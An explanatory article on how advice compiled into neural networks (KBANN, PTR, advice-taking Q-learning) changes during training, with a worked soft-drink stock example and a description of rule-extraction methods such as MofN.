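# How refined advice drifts from what the advisor meant

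## Advice, compiled advice and what the advisor meant

In machine learning, advice is a rule or instruction that a person gives a learning system about how to decide or act. Learning systems also commonly learn from labelled examples, which pair a case with the right answer, and rewards, which score what the system did. A piece of advice covers many cases, including ones nobody has seen yet, whereas a labelled example gives the answer to only one. Advice can also use ideas, such as a likely lawsuit, that are not among the system's inputs.

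People's advice is rarely quite right, so the builders of these systems let further training correct it. Training pushes a rule toward whatever fits the examples or earns the reward. The changed rule may be a better version of what the advisor meant, or it may be something else that happens to score well, and the trained system's accuracy is not enough to tell which.

*Combining Symbolic and Neural Learning* (Shavlik, 1994) describes a process with three stages. Insertion translates a person's rules into a neural network by setting which parts of the network connect and how strongly. Refinement trains that network on examples. Extraction turns the trained network back into readable rules. After insertion, the rules are compiled advice, with the same content as before but in the learner's own form. A person can compare the extracted rules with the originals and then give more advice, which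 starts the cycle again. In *Creating Advice-Taking Reinforcement Learners*, Maclin and Shavlik (1996) gave advice to a learner that trains on rewards. Good advice raised the expected reward no matter when in training they gave it, and later advice could raise it further. Someone checking whether a system still carries its advice may therefore have to check several pieces, given at different times and each followed by a different amount of training.

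Shavlik summed up the promise of the cycle as "approximately-correct symbolic information in, more-accurate symbolic information out". This promise concerns how well the rules fit the task. Whether they are still the advisor's is a separate question. Here, "drift" means any change, for better or worse, that training makes to what the advisor meant. The same question now arises for language models, which developers train to follow written principles and then train further for other ends. The older systems are useful for learning how to answer it because they are small enough for a person to read every rule before and after training.

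### A theory about soft drinks

Koppel, Feldman and Segre (1994), in *Bias-Driven Revision of Logical Domain Theories*, open with an example that fits on a few lines. It is a domain theory, meaning a set of if-then rules, possibly wrong or incomplete, that describes a task. The task here is to recognise when an investor should buy stock in a soft-drink company:

- buy-stock if increased-demand and not product-liability
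- product-liability if popular-product and unsafe-packaging
- increased-demand if popular-product and established-market
- increased-demand if new-market and superior-flavor

The advice is to buy the stock when demand is about to rise and the company is unlikely to face lawsuits over its product. Buy-stock is the final answer. Popular-product, unsafe-packaging and the other market facts are inputs, which someone can observe. Increased-demand and product-liability are intermediate concepts, terms that the advisor introduced to get from the inputs to the answer, and they contain much of what the advisor knows. Any input that a case does not list counts as false, and so does any conclusion that no rule supports.

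Koppel and colleagues then supply six cases with the correct answers.

| Example | What is true of the company | Correct answer | Answer from the four rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | popular-product, unsafe-packaging, established-market | don't buy | don't buy |
| 2 | unsafe-packaging, new-market | buy | don't buy (wrong) |
| 3 | popular-product, established-market, celebrity-endorsement | buy | buy |
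| 4 | popular-product, established-market, superior-flavor | don't buy | buy (wrong) |
| 5 | popular-product, established-market, ecologically-correct | don't buy | buy (wrong) |
| 6 | new-market, celebrity-endorsement | buy | don't buy (wrong) |

The theory gets four of the six examples wrong. Examples 2 and 6 have a new market but no superior flavor, so neither demand rule applies and the theory fails to recommend a purchase when it should. In examples 4 and 5, the product is popular in an established market and nothing suggests a lawsuit, so the theory wrongly recommends a purchase. Example 3 is like examples 4 and 5 except for a celebrity endorsement, which none of the four rules mentions.

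Koppel and colleagues list four ways to repair this for example 2 alone: drop superior-flavor from the new-market rule; drop both conditions from the other demand rule, so that demand always counts as rising; drop increased-demand from the buy-stock rule; or add a new rule to buy if the packaging is unsafe and the market is new. It is hard to imagine an investor who meant the last of these, since it treats unsafe packaging as a point in the company's favour, but the label on example 2 does not rule it out, because all four repairs give the right answer there.

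Koppel and colleagues' revision program, PTR (Probabilistic Theory Revision), adds celebrity-endorsement to the rule about popular products in established markets and removes superior-flavor from the rule about new markets. The revised theory gives the right answer for all six examples. The added condition is based on three cases, one with an endorsement and two without. Endorsements may drive soft-drink sales, but three cases are weak evidence for that, and the investor might have explained examples 4 and 5 differently.

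### From a rule to a unit in a network

PTR keeps the advice in rule form as it edits it. Today, advice more commonly goes into a neural network, and nobody sees it as text again until someone extracts it. The classic example is KBANN (Knowledge-Based Artificial Neural Networks). Towell, Shavlik and Noordewier (1990) gave an early account of it in *Refinement of Approximate Domain Theories by Knowledge-Based Neural Networks*, and Towell and Shavlik (1994) described the translation from rules to network in full in *Knowledge-Based Artificial Neural Networks*.

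A network consists of units joined by links. Each unit holds a number between 0 and 1, its activation, and each link has a weight. To find its own activation, a unit multiplies the activation of every unit that feeds it by the weight of the link between them and adds up the results. It subtracts a fixed number, its bias, and passes what is left through the logistic function:

activation = 1 / (1 + e^−(weighted sum − bias))

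A unit's activation is 0.5 when the weighted sum equals the bias, approaches 1 when the sum is well above the bias, and approaches 0 when it is well below. The unit therefore behaves like a soft yes-or-no test, which is why a rule, also a yes-or-no test, can be translated into one.

KBANN gives each rule a unit, with a link of weight ω for each plain condition and −ω for each negated one. The unit's bias is (P − ½)ω, where P is the number of plain conditions. This puts the bias halfway between the weighted sum when all the conditions hold and the sum when one is missing. Towell and Shavlik usually set ω to 4, which they chose by experiment. The product-liability rule has two plain conditions, so its bias is (2 − ½) × 4 = 6. If the product is popular and the packaging is unsafe, the weighted sum is 8, which is 2 above the bias, and the activation is 0.88. If only one condition is true, the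 sum is 4, which is 2 below the bias, and the activation is 0.12. If neither is true, the activation is about 0.002.

The buy-stock rule also has two conditions, but one is negated, so P is 1 and the bias is 2. Rising demand alone gives a sum of 4, which switches the unit on. With product liability as well, the sum is 4 − 4 = 0 and the unit stays off.

Two rules with the same conclusion need more care. Suppose all four conditions for increased-demand fed a single unit directly. The unit must switch on for popular-product with established-market, and for new-market with superior-flavor. Each of those pairs of weights must therefore add up to more than the bias, and all four weights together to more than twice the bias. But the unit must stay off for popular-product with superior-flavor, and for new-market with established-market. Those pairs use the same four weights, so the total must also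 be at most twice the bias. No set of weights can meet both requirements. KBANN avoids this by giving each rule its own unit and connecting both to an increased-demand unit with a bias of only ω/2, or 2, so that either one is enough to switch it on.

With these settings and before any training, the formulas give the compiled network's buy-stock unit activations of 0.10, 0.15, 0.69, 0.74, 0.69 and 0.22 for examples 1 to 6. If anything above 0.5 counts as "buy", the network gives the same answer as the rules on every example, including the four that the rules get wrong. But the network's answers come in degrees. Example 3 is a plain yes under the rules and 0.69 in the network, because each layer passes on a signal somewhat short of 1. A fairly small adjustment could change some of the network's answers.

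KBANN then allows for things the advisor left out. It adds input units for features that are not in the rules but that an expert thinks may matter, which in this example would include celebrity-endorsement and ecologically-correct. It links every unit at one level to every unit at the next with a weight of zero, then adds a tiny random number to every weight and bias. These changes don't affect the network's initial answers. But every input, even one that has nothing to do with lawsuits, now has a link to the product-liability unit, and training can strengthen any of those links.

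### Wording, coverage and purpose

"What the advisor meant" is too vague to check anything against. It has at least three parts, and the product-liability rule illustrates all of them.

The wording is the rule as written, which here is "product-liability if popular-product and unsafe-packaging". It is the easiest part to compare because one can count the differences between two texts.

The rule's coverage is the set of cases it decides and how it decides them. The six examples use seven inputs in total, which allow 128 combinations. The rule concludes product liability in the 32 combinations where the product is popular and the packaging is unsafe. Of the six examples, only example 1 is among those 32.

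Koppel and colleagues explain the rule's purpose in a sentence beside the rules. A popular product is an attractive target for sabotage, and a saboteur can get into packaging that is not tamper-proof. Sabotage leads to harm, which leads to lawsuits. The rule includes none of this, so a reader who had only the four lines might suppose that "unsafe" meant bottles that shatter, and that popularity mattered because more customers would be cut.

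Any of the three can change while another stays the same. Splitting the product-liability rule into one version for established markets and one for all others would change the wording but none of the answers. PTR's revision of the soft-drink theory leaves the text of the buy-stock rule unchanged, but the rule now gives different answers on four of the six examples because the rules that define increased-demand have changed. Comparing only the text of the buy-stock rule would miss this drift.

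A rule can lose its purpose even if its wording and coverage stay the same. Suppose the people who collect the data begin to tick "unsafe-packaging" for bottles that break easily, and stop ticking it for bottles with no seal. The rule still gives the same answer for every combination of ticked boxes, but it no longer serves as a warning of sabotage. A change in wording and coverage can also leave the purpose intact. For example, training might produce a second rule, under which a product with a celebrity endorsement and unsafe packaging also brings product liability. The investor might well welcome this addition, since someone who wants attention could target a product endorsed by a celebrity as readily as a popular drink. An outsider could only guess at the investor's view, and would have no basis even for a guess without the sentence about sabotage.

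These cases are also the reason to define drift neutrally. Measuring wording or coverage can show that the advice changed, but judging whether the change is an improvement or a loss requires some knowledge of the advice's purpose, which training does not provide.

### What to record before training

Checking later whether refined advice still matches what the advisor meant mostly requires the original rules, the advisor's confidence in each rule and reason for it, and labelled cases for each intermediate concept. These are easy to write down before the advice is refined but hard to reconstruct afterwards.

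The record should contain the rules exactly as the advisor wrote them, with a definition of every input. Even the order of a rule's conditions can carry meaning. Clancey (1982), in *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System*, found that in MYCIN, a program that advised on infectious diseases, this order determined what the program tried to establish first. One rule makes it establish that a patient has meningitis before checking whether the meningitis is bacterial. The physicians who wrote the rules had reasons for such choices, but nobody recorded those reasons.

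Labels on the final answer are not enough to preserve what the advisor meant. PTR's revised soft-drink theory still gets all six examples right if the product-liability rule is deleted. Example 1, the only one with a popular product in unsafe packaging, then gets "don't buy" because it lacks a celebrity endorsement. Training could therefore remove the investor's whole concern about sabotage without lowering the score on the examples. The loss would appear only in a case such as a popular product with unsafe packaging in a new market, where the revised theory recommends against buying with the rule and in favour without it.

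A stranger way for a network to fit the labels is to switch on product-liability for examples 4 and 5, which need the answer "don't buy". If training raised the weights connecting superior-flavor and ecologically-correct to the product-liability unit from zero to about 4, the network would get both examples right. The unit would still be called product-liability, but it would switch on for any popular drink that tastes good.

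Methods that turn networks back into rules depend on units keeping their meaning during training. In *Extracting Refined Rules from Knowledge-Based Neural Networks*, Towell and Shavlik (1993) put the advisor's names on the rules they extract, assuming that training leaves the meaning of each unit largely alone. Meanings were usually quite stable in the networks they examined, but they cite earlier work in which Sutton questions whether this holds in general. Shavlik also warned that anyone who reuses the names has to make sure that each unit still matches its symbol after training. The direct way to check is to test the unit on cases where the advisor has labelled the intermediate concept itself. For example, the advisor might label a popular drink with a superior flavor in sealed bottles as having no product liability, and a popular drink in unsealed bottles as having product liability,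 whatever the market. For a concept with two conditions, a dozen such cases would help a lot, provided they also vary the inputs that the rule leaves out, since training can make the unit depend on those inputs.

The advisor's confidence is the cheapest item to collect. Koppel and colleagues attach a number between 0 and 1 to each part of the theory, which stands for the user's confidence that the part needs no repair. In their example the user is surer that rising demand belongs in the buy-stock rule than that the absence of product liability does. The number combines two judgments that are worth asking for separately: how sure the advisor is that a condition belongs in the rule at all, and how sure that nothing is missing from the definition beneath it. An investor could be certain that lawsuits matter and quite unsure that popularity and packaging are the only things that cause them. Where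 the expert gives no figures, PTR fills in default ones, so a record should mark which numbers came from a person. It should also keep the originals, because PTR overwrites them as it works through the examples. (Their use as a brake on training belongs with the methods for limiting change.)

The reason for each rule takes the most effort to write down, and advisors tend to leave it out. MYCIN is the best-documented case. Clancey and his colleagues tried to use its rules to teach medical students and found that the program could not justify them, because it stored the link from evidence to conclusion without the grounds for it. People who had not written the rules also found them hard to modify. Clancey added that an expert can break a rule in an unusual case by reasoning about why the rule exists. A system that has only the rule cannot do this, and neither can a person who later has to judge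 whether training was right to change it. In Clancey (1993), *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"*, he recalled writing an essay in 1975 on why a simple rule about tetracycline, an antibiotic, and patients under the age of seven was so difficult to understand. The reason for the rule is that the drug can permanently stain teeth that are still forming, and someone needs to know this to judge which changes to the age limit would be sensible.

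A fuller record of this kind comes from oil exploration. In *Representation and Use of Explicit Justifications for Knowledge Base Refinement*, Smith, Mitchell and colleagues (1985) worked with a program that infers underground rock structures from measurements taken down a borehole. One of its rules identifies a certain type of geological fault partly by a pattern in the data less than 50 feet long. The researchers wrote out by hand the chain of beliefs behind the rule: the distorted rock beside such a fault is less than 13 feet thick and lies at an angle of less than 75 degrees, so a borehole through it meets less than 13 / cos 75°, or about 50 feet, of distorted rock. Both the thickness and the angle come from experience of faults in the Gulf Coast. The rule does not mention the Gulf Coast, because that condition rarely fails and does little harm when it does. The condition was kept only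 in the justification.

Now suppose that refinement raises the threshold by 40 per cent, to 70 feet. Someone who has the justification, and not just the rule, can ask whether the new data come from outside the Gulf Coast. If they do, the change may be what the geologist would have wanted. If they don't, either the thickness or the angle was wrong, or the training has picked up something else. Smith and colleagues also tagged each belief as true by definition, derived from theory, based on statistical experience, or assumed by default for lack of information. These tags also help in judging a change, because one that contradicts a definition calls for much more suspicion than one that corrects a default.

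Clancey wrote in his 1993 notes that in the 1970s he and his colleagues thought of a recorded reason as objective documentation of why a rule was correct. He later came to regard it as a rationale that people supply after the fact, which helps a later reader interpret why someone wrote the rule but does not prove the rule right. The investor may be mistaken about sabotage, but the sentence about it is still the best evidence of what the product-liability rule was for. It is stronger evidence if the investor wrote it before seeing what training did to the rule.

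## How training changes compiled advice

Compilation turns the soft-drink rules into a few dozen numbers, and refinement changes those numbers slightly with every example. No step in the procedure works on a whole rule. Any change to the product-liability rule is the sum of many small changes to one unit's weights and bias, so a single small change is the easiest place to start.

### One step of training

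Towell and Shavlik refine their networks with backpropagation, the standard way to train a network on labelled examples. It compares the network's output with the right answer, then changes every weight a little in the direction that shrinks the gap:

change in weight = learning rate × error signal of the receiving unit × activation of the sending unit

The learning rate is a small fixed number, here 0.1. Training subtracts the learning rate times the error signal from a unit's bias, because a lower bias makes the unit easier to switch on. The output unit's error signal is the right answer (1 or 0) minus its activation. The error signal for a unit further back is the error signal of the unit it feeds, times the weight of the link between them, times a(1 − a), where a is the further-back unit's own activation. If it feeds several units, their contributions add up.

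Example 5 is a popular, ecologically correct drink in an established market. The right answer is "don't buy", but the compiled network outputs 0.69, so the error signal at buy-stock is −0.69. Multiplying this by the weight of −4 on the link from product-liability gives +2.77. The product-liability unit has an activation a of 0.12, so multiplying again by a(1 − a), which is 0.105, gives the unit an error signal of 0.29. The sign is positive because a more active product-liability unit would have brought the output closer to "don't buy". The weight from popular-product therefore rises from 4 to 4.029, and the bias falls from 6 to 5.971.

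The weight from unsafe-packaging stays at 4 because that input is 0 in example 5, and the weight change is multiplied by the input. Training changes only the weights on links from active inputs, so a condition that seldom holds in the training examples keeps roughly the weight that compilation gave it. That is not evidence that the examples support the condition. Towell and Shavlik's 1993 experiments, however, also used weight decay, which slightly shrinks all the weights during training, so the weight on a condition that never holds slowly shrinks toward 0. If both product-liability weights fell below 3 while the bias stayed at 6, the unit would no longer switch on even for a popular product in unsafe packaging.

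Example 5 also changes two links into the product-liability unit that KBANN added for completeness, with weights of about zero. The weights on these links, from established-market and ecologically-correct, both rise by 0.029, the same amount as popular-product's. The formula treats added links and links from the advisor's rule the same way unless the builder adds a penalty for changing the original weights.

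The error also reaches the demand rules. "Don't buy" could be right because demand is flat or because lawsuits are likely, and the label doesn't show which, so backpropagation adjusts the rules for both. It lowers the two weights in the rule about popular products in established markets by 0.017 each and raises the product-liability weights by 0.029. The product-liability weights change more only because the demand rule is one layer further from the output, and at these weights the extra layer weakens the signal. So where drift occurs can depend on the shape of the network as well as on the evidence.

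How easily examples overturn confident advice also depends on the measure of error. Compiled networks often start with outputs near 0 or 1, whether or not those answers are right. Under the older measure, half the squared gap, the output unit's error signal is the gap multiplied by a(1 − a). An output of 0.99 that should be 0 then produces a signal of about −0.01, and the network barely changes. Rumelhart and colleagues, whose formulation of backpropagation KBANN uses, considered this an advantage because it makes a network resistant to noisy examples, but it also makes confidently wrong advice hard to correct. Towell and Shavlik switched to cross-entropy, which removes the factor a(1 − a) at the output and gives a signal of −0.99 in the same case (the figures for example 5 also use this measure). They found that it improved training time and accuracy on new cases.

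The factor still applies to units further back under either measure. In example 6, the product is neither popular nor in unsafe packaging, so the product-liability unit's activation is only 0.002. The network's answer is badly wrong, but the unit's bias moves by less than 0.001. Training mostly changes a rule in cases where it nearly applies or only just applies.

### When one condition takes over

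Without example 3, the examples with popular products (1, 4 and 5) are all "don't buy", and the other two (2 and 6) are both "buy". Popularity now predicts the right answer perfectly, and the first round of training already moves the product-liability unit toward relying on it. Summed over the five examples, the changes raise the weight from popular-product by 0.064 and lower the weight from unsafe-packaging by 0.032. The decrease comes from example 2, a company with unsafe packaging whose stock is still a "buy".

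Suppose this continues until the weights are 7 and 3, with the bias still at 6. (These are round numbers that make the arithmetic easy. A real training run would also change the bias, and it would share the change with established-market, since that input and popular-product always occur together in these five examples.) The unit's activations are then:

| What is true of the product | Weights 4 and 4 | Weights 7 and 3 |
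|---|---|---|
| Popular, unsafe packaging | 0.88 | 0.98 |
| Popular only | 0.12 | 0.73 |
| Unsafe packaging only | 0.12 | 0.05 |
| Neither | 0.002 | 0.002 |

Popularity alone now switches the unit on, so the rule has in effect become "product-liability if popular-product". Unsafe packaging only strengthens the unit's output. The unit now signals liability for 64 of the 128 possible combinations of inputs, up from 32.

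This change improves the network's fit to the examples. Its outputs for examples 4 and 5 fall from 0.74 and 0.69 to 0.20 and 0.16, so both answers are now right. A separate change among the demand rules, doubling the weight from new-market to its rule's unit, is enough to correct examples 2 and 6. The network then gets all five examples right, while the compiled version got only one.

The investor was worried about sabotage, but the changed unit signals lawsuits over any popular drink, even one in tamper-proof bottles. Example 3, the popular product with a celebrity endorsement, shows the problem. The right answer is "buy", which the compiled network gave with an output of 0.69, but the refined network's output is 0.16.

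Keeping example 3 in the training set would have helped by lowering the weight from popular-product. The reduction would have been 0.013 in the first round and 0.066 in a round at weights of 7 and 3, because the error on example 3 is larger by then. But training could still have reached a strange solution by giving celebrity-endorsement a weight of −4 into the product-liability unit. The network would then get all six examples right, but its weights would imply that popularity causes lawsuits and celebrity endorsements protect against them. If no input records the real difference between example 3 and examples 4 and 5, training can only account for it through the inputs it has.

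Stopping training limits such changes. In their 1993 experiments, Towell and Shavlik stopped when every training output was within 0.2 of its target, when the network had gone through every example 500 times, or when five more rounds brought no improvement. Stopping once the examples fit may be part of the reason that units in their networks usually kept their meanings, though the weights of 7 and 3 already bring examples 1, 4 and 5 within 0.2 of their targets.

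### From all the conditions to most of them

Training tends to soften longer rules. A rule with six plain conditions compiles to six weights of 4 and a bias of 22. The weighted sum is 24 when all six conditions hold, 20 when five do and 16 when four do. If many training examples have the answer yes but are missing one condition, each of them lowers the bias and raises the weights of the five conditions that hold. Even if the weights stayed at 4, five conditions would be enough once the bias fell below 20, and four would be enough once it fell below 16. The result is an M-of-N rule, which holds when at least M of N listed conditions are true. With all the weights at 4, the matching bias is (M − ½) × 4. A strict rule is the case where M equals N, so training can gradually change a strict rule into a looser one, or the reverse.

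Towell and Shavlik found this softening when they trained a network to recognise promoters, short stretches of DNA that come before genes. Their rules came from published lists of the most probable nucleotide, or DNA letter, at each position, but no position has the same letter in every promoter. In one group of rules, the letters of the sequence T-A-T each have a probability of about 0.85. If they varied independently, even a rule that required only those three letters would miss nearly four promoters in ten. The actual rules required much more and recognised none of the 53 promoters in the data.

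One of the original rules for the minus 35 site required the six letters C-T-T-G-A-C in a row. After training, a rule for the same site required only three out of five of those letters. Training left another rule for the site unchanged. Training can also add exceptions as it loosens a rule. In one of the trained rules for the neighbouring minus 10 site, a T at a certain position counts strongly in favour, but the rule can never hold if a C or G is there instead.

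The softer rules suit the biology here. Promoter activity depends on bonds between the DNA and a protein, and according to Towell and Shavlik it can occur if enough of several possible bonds form, so a partial match is close to what a biologist would mean. The product-liability rule, however, needs both of its conditions because they are parts of one story about sabotage. The same formula changes both rules, and the weights alone do not show whether a partial match fits what the advisor meant.

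### Refinement by reward

An agent that learns from reward has no labelled answers to compare itself with. Maclin and Shavlik's advice-taking agent uses Q-learning, a method that estimates how much reward each possible action will bring in the long run. Later rewards count for less. If γ is a number between 0 and 1, the quantity to estimate is:

reward now + γ × reward one step later + γ² × reward two steps later + …

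The estimates come from a neural network that takes a description of the agent's situation and outputs one estimate for each action. The agent usually chooses the action with the highest estimate.

Maclin and Shavlik described an early version of the design in *Incorporating Advice into Agents That Learn from Reinforcements* (1994) and developed it further in 1996. An observer watches the agent and occasionally writes an instruction in a simple programming language. Nandivada's lecture slides on the 1994 version, *Artificial Neural Networks (1 of 4)* (2000), give examples from a video game in which the agent can move or push in four directions or do nothing. One instruction is to move east and then north if an enemy is near to the west and an obstacle is near to the north. Another, for a surrounded agent, is to keep pushing and moving east until it is no longer surrounded or can no longer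 push.

The compiler adds units to the network for each piece of advice, as KBANN does for a rule, but it can do so during training. For the instruction to go east and then north, one unit switches on when the enemy and the obstacle are in the right places. It raises the estimate for moving east and switches on a memory unit. On the next step, a third unit switches on if the memory unit was on and the agent has just moved east, and it raises the estimate for moving north. Loops work similarly, with memory units that record which action comes next.

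Once compiled into the network, the observer's instruction "move east" becomes a prediction that training can test, namely that moving east will bring more reward than the agent had estimated.

For example, suppose the network estimates 0.8 for moving north and 0.6 for moving east, and the advice adds 0.5 to the estimate for east, raising it to 1.1. The agent goes east, receives no reward, and reaches a situation where its best estimate is 0.7. With γ at 0.9, the move was worth 0 + 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63, well below the predicted 1.1. Training therefore lowers the estimate for east by changing all the links that contributed to it, including the one from the advice unit. After enough outcomes like this, the estimate for east drops below 0.8 and the agent goes north instead.

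At that point the agent ignores the advice, but the advice remains in the network with much of its weight intact. Q-learning corrects only the estimate for the action the agent takes, so the estimate for an action it no longer chooses is corrected only when the agent happens to try that action again. Bad advice that the agent still follows can also keep it away from the experience that would correct the advice. For example, an agent that follows advice to flee from every enemy rarely finds out what it could gain by staying.

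Nandivada reports the main results of the 1994 experiments. Agents trained for 1,000 episodes (runs of the game), then received one of four pieces of advice and trained for 2,000 more. Comparison agents trained for 3,000 episodes with no advice. Maclin and Shavlik measured total reward and counted what the agents did.

| Advice | Average total reward | Enemies captured | Rewards collected | Survival time (actions) |
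|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.32 | 0.15 | 3.09 | 32.7 |
| SimpleMoves | 1.92 | 0.28 | 3.79 | 39.6 |
| NonLocalMoves | 2.01 | 0.26 | 3.95 | 39.1 |
| ElimEnemies | 1.87 | 0.44 | 3.50 | 38.3 |
| Surrounded | 1.72 | 0.30 | 3.48 | 46.2 |

Every piece of advice raised the total reward, by between 30 and 52 per cent, and all the gains were statistically significant at the 99 per cent level. The other columns are more useful for judging drift, because total reward alone can't show how each piece of advice affected behaviour. The agents with advice about eliminating enemies captured the most enemies, nearly three times as many as the agents without advice. Those with advice about being surrounded survived the longest. Each piece of advice seems to have had a distinct effect on behaviour that was still present after training.

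This is still indirect evidence. An agent might capture more enemies because it follows the advice in the situations the observer had in mind, or because the advice led it early on to a different tactic, which it kept. To tell these apart, someone would have to put the trained agent in situations where the advice applies and record what it does, or examine the advice units directly. Nandivada's account includes neither test. In the abstract of their 1996 paper, Maclin and Shavlik report their results as expected reward, including a comparison in which their method did better than a naive way of using advice. Those results show that advice helped the agent, but not how much of the advice remained after training.

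Maclin and Shavlik's experiment on timing also leaves open how much training changed the advice. They gave advice after 0, 1,000 or 2,000 episodes, and the agents converged to about the same reward. But the earliest advice went through 2,000 more episodes of training than the latest, so it could have changed more even though the rewards were similar.

Nandivada relates the design to a 1981 scheme by Hayes-Roth, Klahr and Mostow that includes judging the worth of a piece of advice. Maclin and Shavlik largely leave this to Q-learning, expecting it to remove the effects of poor advice, though the observer can also counteract bad advice with more advice. The advice is then judged by its effect on reward, which may not include everything the observer cared about. If an observer told the agent to avoid a certain corridor for a reason that never affects the score, training would correct the instruction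 as if it were a mistake whenever the corridor was a shortcut.

### Following, refining or ignoring advice

Later designs make the choice between advice and experience more explicit. One approach keeps the advice outside the model and trains the model to minimise three things together:

size of the model + C × disagreement with the data + μ × disagreement with the advice

The builder chooses C and μ. With a large μ the model follows the advice closely, and with a small one the data can override it. In between, the model may follow the advice in some situations and depart from it in others. The advice stays as the person wrote it, so the last term is a running measure of how far the model has departed from it. A compiled network has no such reference point unless someone keeps the original rules.

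The ability to depart from advice matters most when the advice comes from another task. In *Transfer Learning via Advice Taking*, Torrey, Shavlik and colleagues have a program learn rules for when an action succeeds in one task, then give those rules to a learner as advice on another. A person supplies the mapping between the two tasks. The rules will not fit the new task perfectly, so the learner must be able to benefit from them anyway.

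This kind of refinement can narrow a rule to the cases where it works. People advised an agent playing a Super Mario game to jump to the right when it met a Goomba, one of the game's walking enemies. The agent learned that this was good advice when the Goomba was to its right and neither too near nor too far, but bad advice when the Goomba was above it. The advisors would probably accept that correction, since they presumably wanted the agent to jump so that it would stay alive.

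Advice has the least lasting influence in designs that use it only to decide what to try first. The learner explores the recommended actions before others, but its final estimates depend on what it experiences. In some of these designs, the learner provably reaches the best policy, or comes close, even if the advice is misleading, so bad advice only slows learning. Training can also discard good advice, because the learner keeps following advice only where the reward supports it.

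### Advice that training cannot undo

Training can also fail to change advice that is plainly wrong. Towell and Shavlik found this in 1993 with the MONKS problems, a set of artificial tests in which the correct rule is known. The cases are 432 imaginary figures that differ in six features, such as head shape and jacket colour. In the first problem, a figure counts as a "monk" if its head and body have the same shape or its jacket is red. In the second, it counts if exactly two of these six statements are true: its head is round, its body is round, it is smiling, it holds a sword, its jacket is red, and it wears a tie.

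Towell and Shavlik corrupted the correct rules by deleting conditions, adding unnecessary ones, or swapping a correct condition for an unnecessary one. In the first problem they also reversed some conditions, so that the advice was the opposite of the truth. In the second they also changed the number of statements that had to be true, or replaced "exactly" with "at least". They compiled the corrupted versions into networks and trained each network on a small set of figures, which they enlarged until the network and the rules they extracted from it both classified all 432 figures correctly.

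The networks recovered from all five corruptions of the first problem, including the reversed conditions. On the second problem, seven of the 15 corrupted rule sets left the network unable to learn even its own training examples. Swapping a single condition was enough to cause this, and so was requiring exactly four or five true statements or changing "exactly" to "at least".

An ordinary network, which started from random weights and had no advice, did better. It reliably learned the second problem from 47 per cent of the figures, or about 203. Towell and Shavlik had hoped that a network with bad advice would, at worst, behave like one with none. They were moderately surprised that it did not, because none of the corruptions was particularly severe. They explained that the networks with bad advice fell into local minima, which are settings of the weights where every small change increases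 the error even though a much better setting exists elsewhere. Backpropagation changes the weights only in small steps, so it cannot cross the worse settings in between.

The "at least" versions may face a simpler obstacle. A rule such as "at least two of these six" needs only one unit, and no set of weights on one unit can express "exactly two". If one of the six statements is already true, making a second one true has to switch the unit on, so its weight must be positive. But if two others are already true, making that same statement true has to switch the unit off, so its weight must be negative. The network needs at least one more unit, to detect when three or more statements are true. In their 1994 paper, Towell and Shavlik note that rules with no intermediate conclusions compile to a network with no units between input and output unless the builder adds some. Without added units, more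 training or more examples would not help.

Even the networks that learned their training examples sometimes failed on other figures. Towell and Shavlik traced these errors to links whose weights started near zero and had picked up accidental patterns in the training examples. Each weight was small, but together they could change an answer. A network could therefore contain the advisor's rule in correct form and still give answers that departed from it.

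These tests matter because old advice can survive intact in a trained system when training has no way to remove it. Its survival therefore doesn't show that the examples confirmed it. This problem was easy to detect in the MONKS networks, which could not get their own training examples right. It is harder to detect from reward, because the highest possible reward is often unknown and an agent held back by poor advice may look like one that has finished learning.

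## Reading the rules back out of a trained network

Rules extracted from a trained network can describe it incorrectly. Their fidelity is how often they give the same answer as the network, while accuracy is how often an answer is right. Rules with perfect fidelity must also reproduce the network's mistakes, so correcting any of those mistakes lowers fidelity.

Some extraction methods read the weights and work out which inputs switch each unit on. Others ignore the inside of the network, feed it cases and fit rules to its answers. *Bern2Edge* (2026), which proposes a way to compile networks for small devices, uses the current names for these methods, calling the first kind decompositional and the second pedagogical.

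For someone checking advice, the main difference is that reading the weights keeps the intermediate concepts and querying doesn't. Reading the weights produces a separate rule for the product-liability unit, which a person can compare with the investor's original. Querying produces rules that go straight from the inputs to buy-stock, so product-liability never appears in them. But a rule with the investor's label is informative only if the unit still represents what the label suggests, and querying doesn't depend on that.

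### Searching for sets of links

Towell and Shavlik compared two methods of extracting rules from a trained network's weights. Both methods assume that every unit is either almost fully on or almost fully off, so each link carries either its whole weight or nothing. A unit then switches on when the weights of its active links add up to more than its bias. Extracting the unit's rule means finding the sets of links whose total weight exceeds that bias.

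Subset search looks for sets of links whose total weight exceeds a unit's bias, and writes a rule for each. It tries each link alone, then every pair, then every set of three. If negative links could cancel the total, the rule also requires enough of them to be off. The search then deletes any rule that is a special case of a shorter one. Suppose training has moved the product-liability unit's weights to 7 for popular-product and 3 for unsafe-packaging, with a bias of 6. Popular-product exceeds the bias alone and unsafe-packaging does not. The pair also exceeds it, but its rule is deleted as a special case of the rule for popular-product. The search returns "product-liability if popular-product", so the investor can see that the packaging condition is gone.

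Searching every set of links is impractical for large networks because a unit with n incoming links has 2ⁿ sets. That is 4 for two links and about 4 × 10⁶⁸ for 228 links, the number of inputs in one of Towell and Shavlik's networks. Practical versions therefore stop early. Saito and Nakano, who published a similar method in 1988, allowed at most four conditions per rule and still extracted more than 400 rules for one of 23 output units. Towell and Shavlik instead limited the number of rules. Their subset search still produced 322 rules with 1,582 conditions for the 228-input network, and the rules matched the network less faithfully because the limit left out some that the network in effect contained.

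Many of the extracted rules were also parts of a broader rule. If a unit has equal positive links from B, C and D and an equally strong negative link from E, the search can return four rules that together mean "at least three of B, C, D and not-E". Towell and Shavlik saw this pattern often enough to design a method for finding it.

### The six steps of MofN

Towell and Shavlik's method, MofN, treats links of about the same weight as interchangeable, so only the number of active links in a group matters. *Interpretation of Artificial Neural Networks* illustrates it with a unit Z that has a bias of 10.9 and seven incoming links. The links from A, C and F have weights close to 6.1, and those from B, D, E and G have weights close to 1.1.

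1. **Cluster the links.** Each link starts as its own group. The program keeps merging the two closest groups until no two are within 0.25 of each other. Unit Z ends up with one group of three links and one of four.
2. **Average.** Every link in a group gets the group's average weight, here 6.1 or 1.1.
3. **Eliminate.** The program drops groups that cannot affect whether the unit switches on. Shavlik (1992), in *A Framework for Combining Symbolic and Neural Learning*, works through the cases for this unit. With at most one of A, C and F active, the sum is at most 6.1 + 4 × 1.1 = 10.5, which is below the bias whatever the weak links do. With two active it is at least 12.2, which is above the bias without any help. The four weak links therefore go. A second test runs through the training examples, switches off each remaining group in turn, and drops the group if this never makes a difference.
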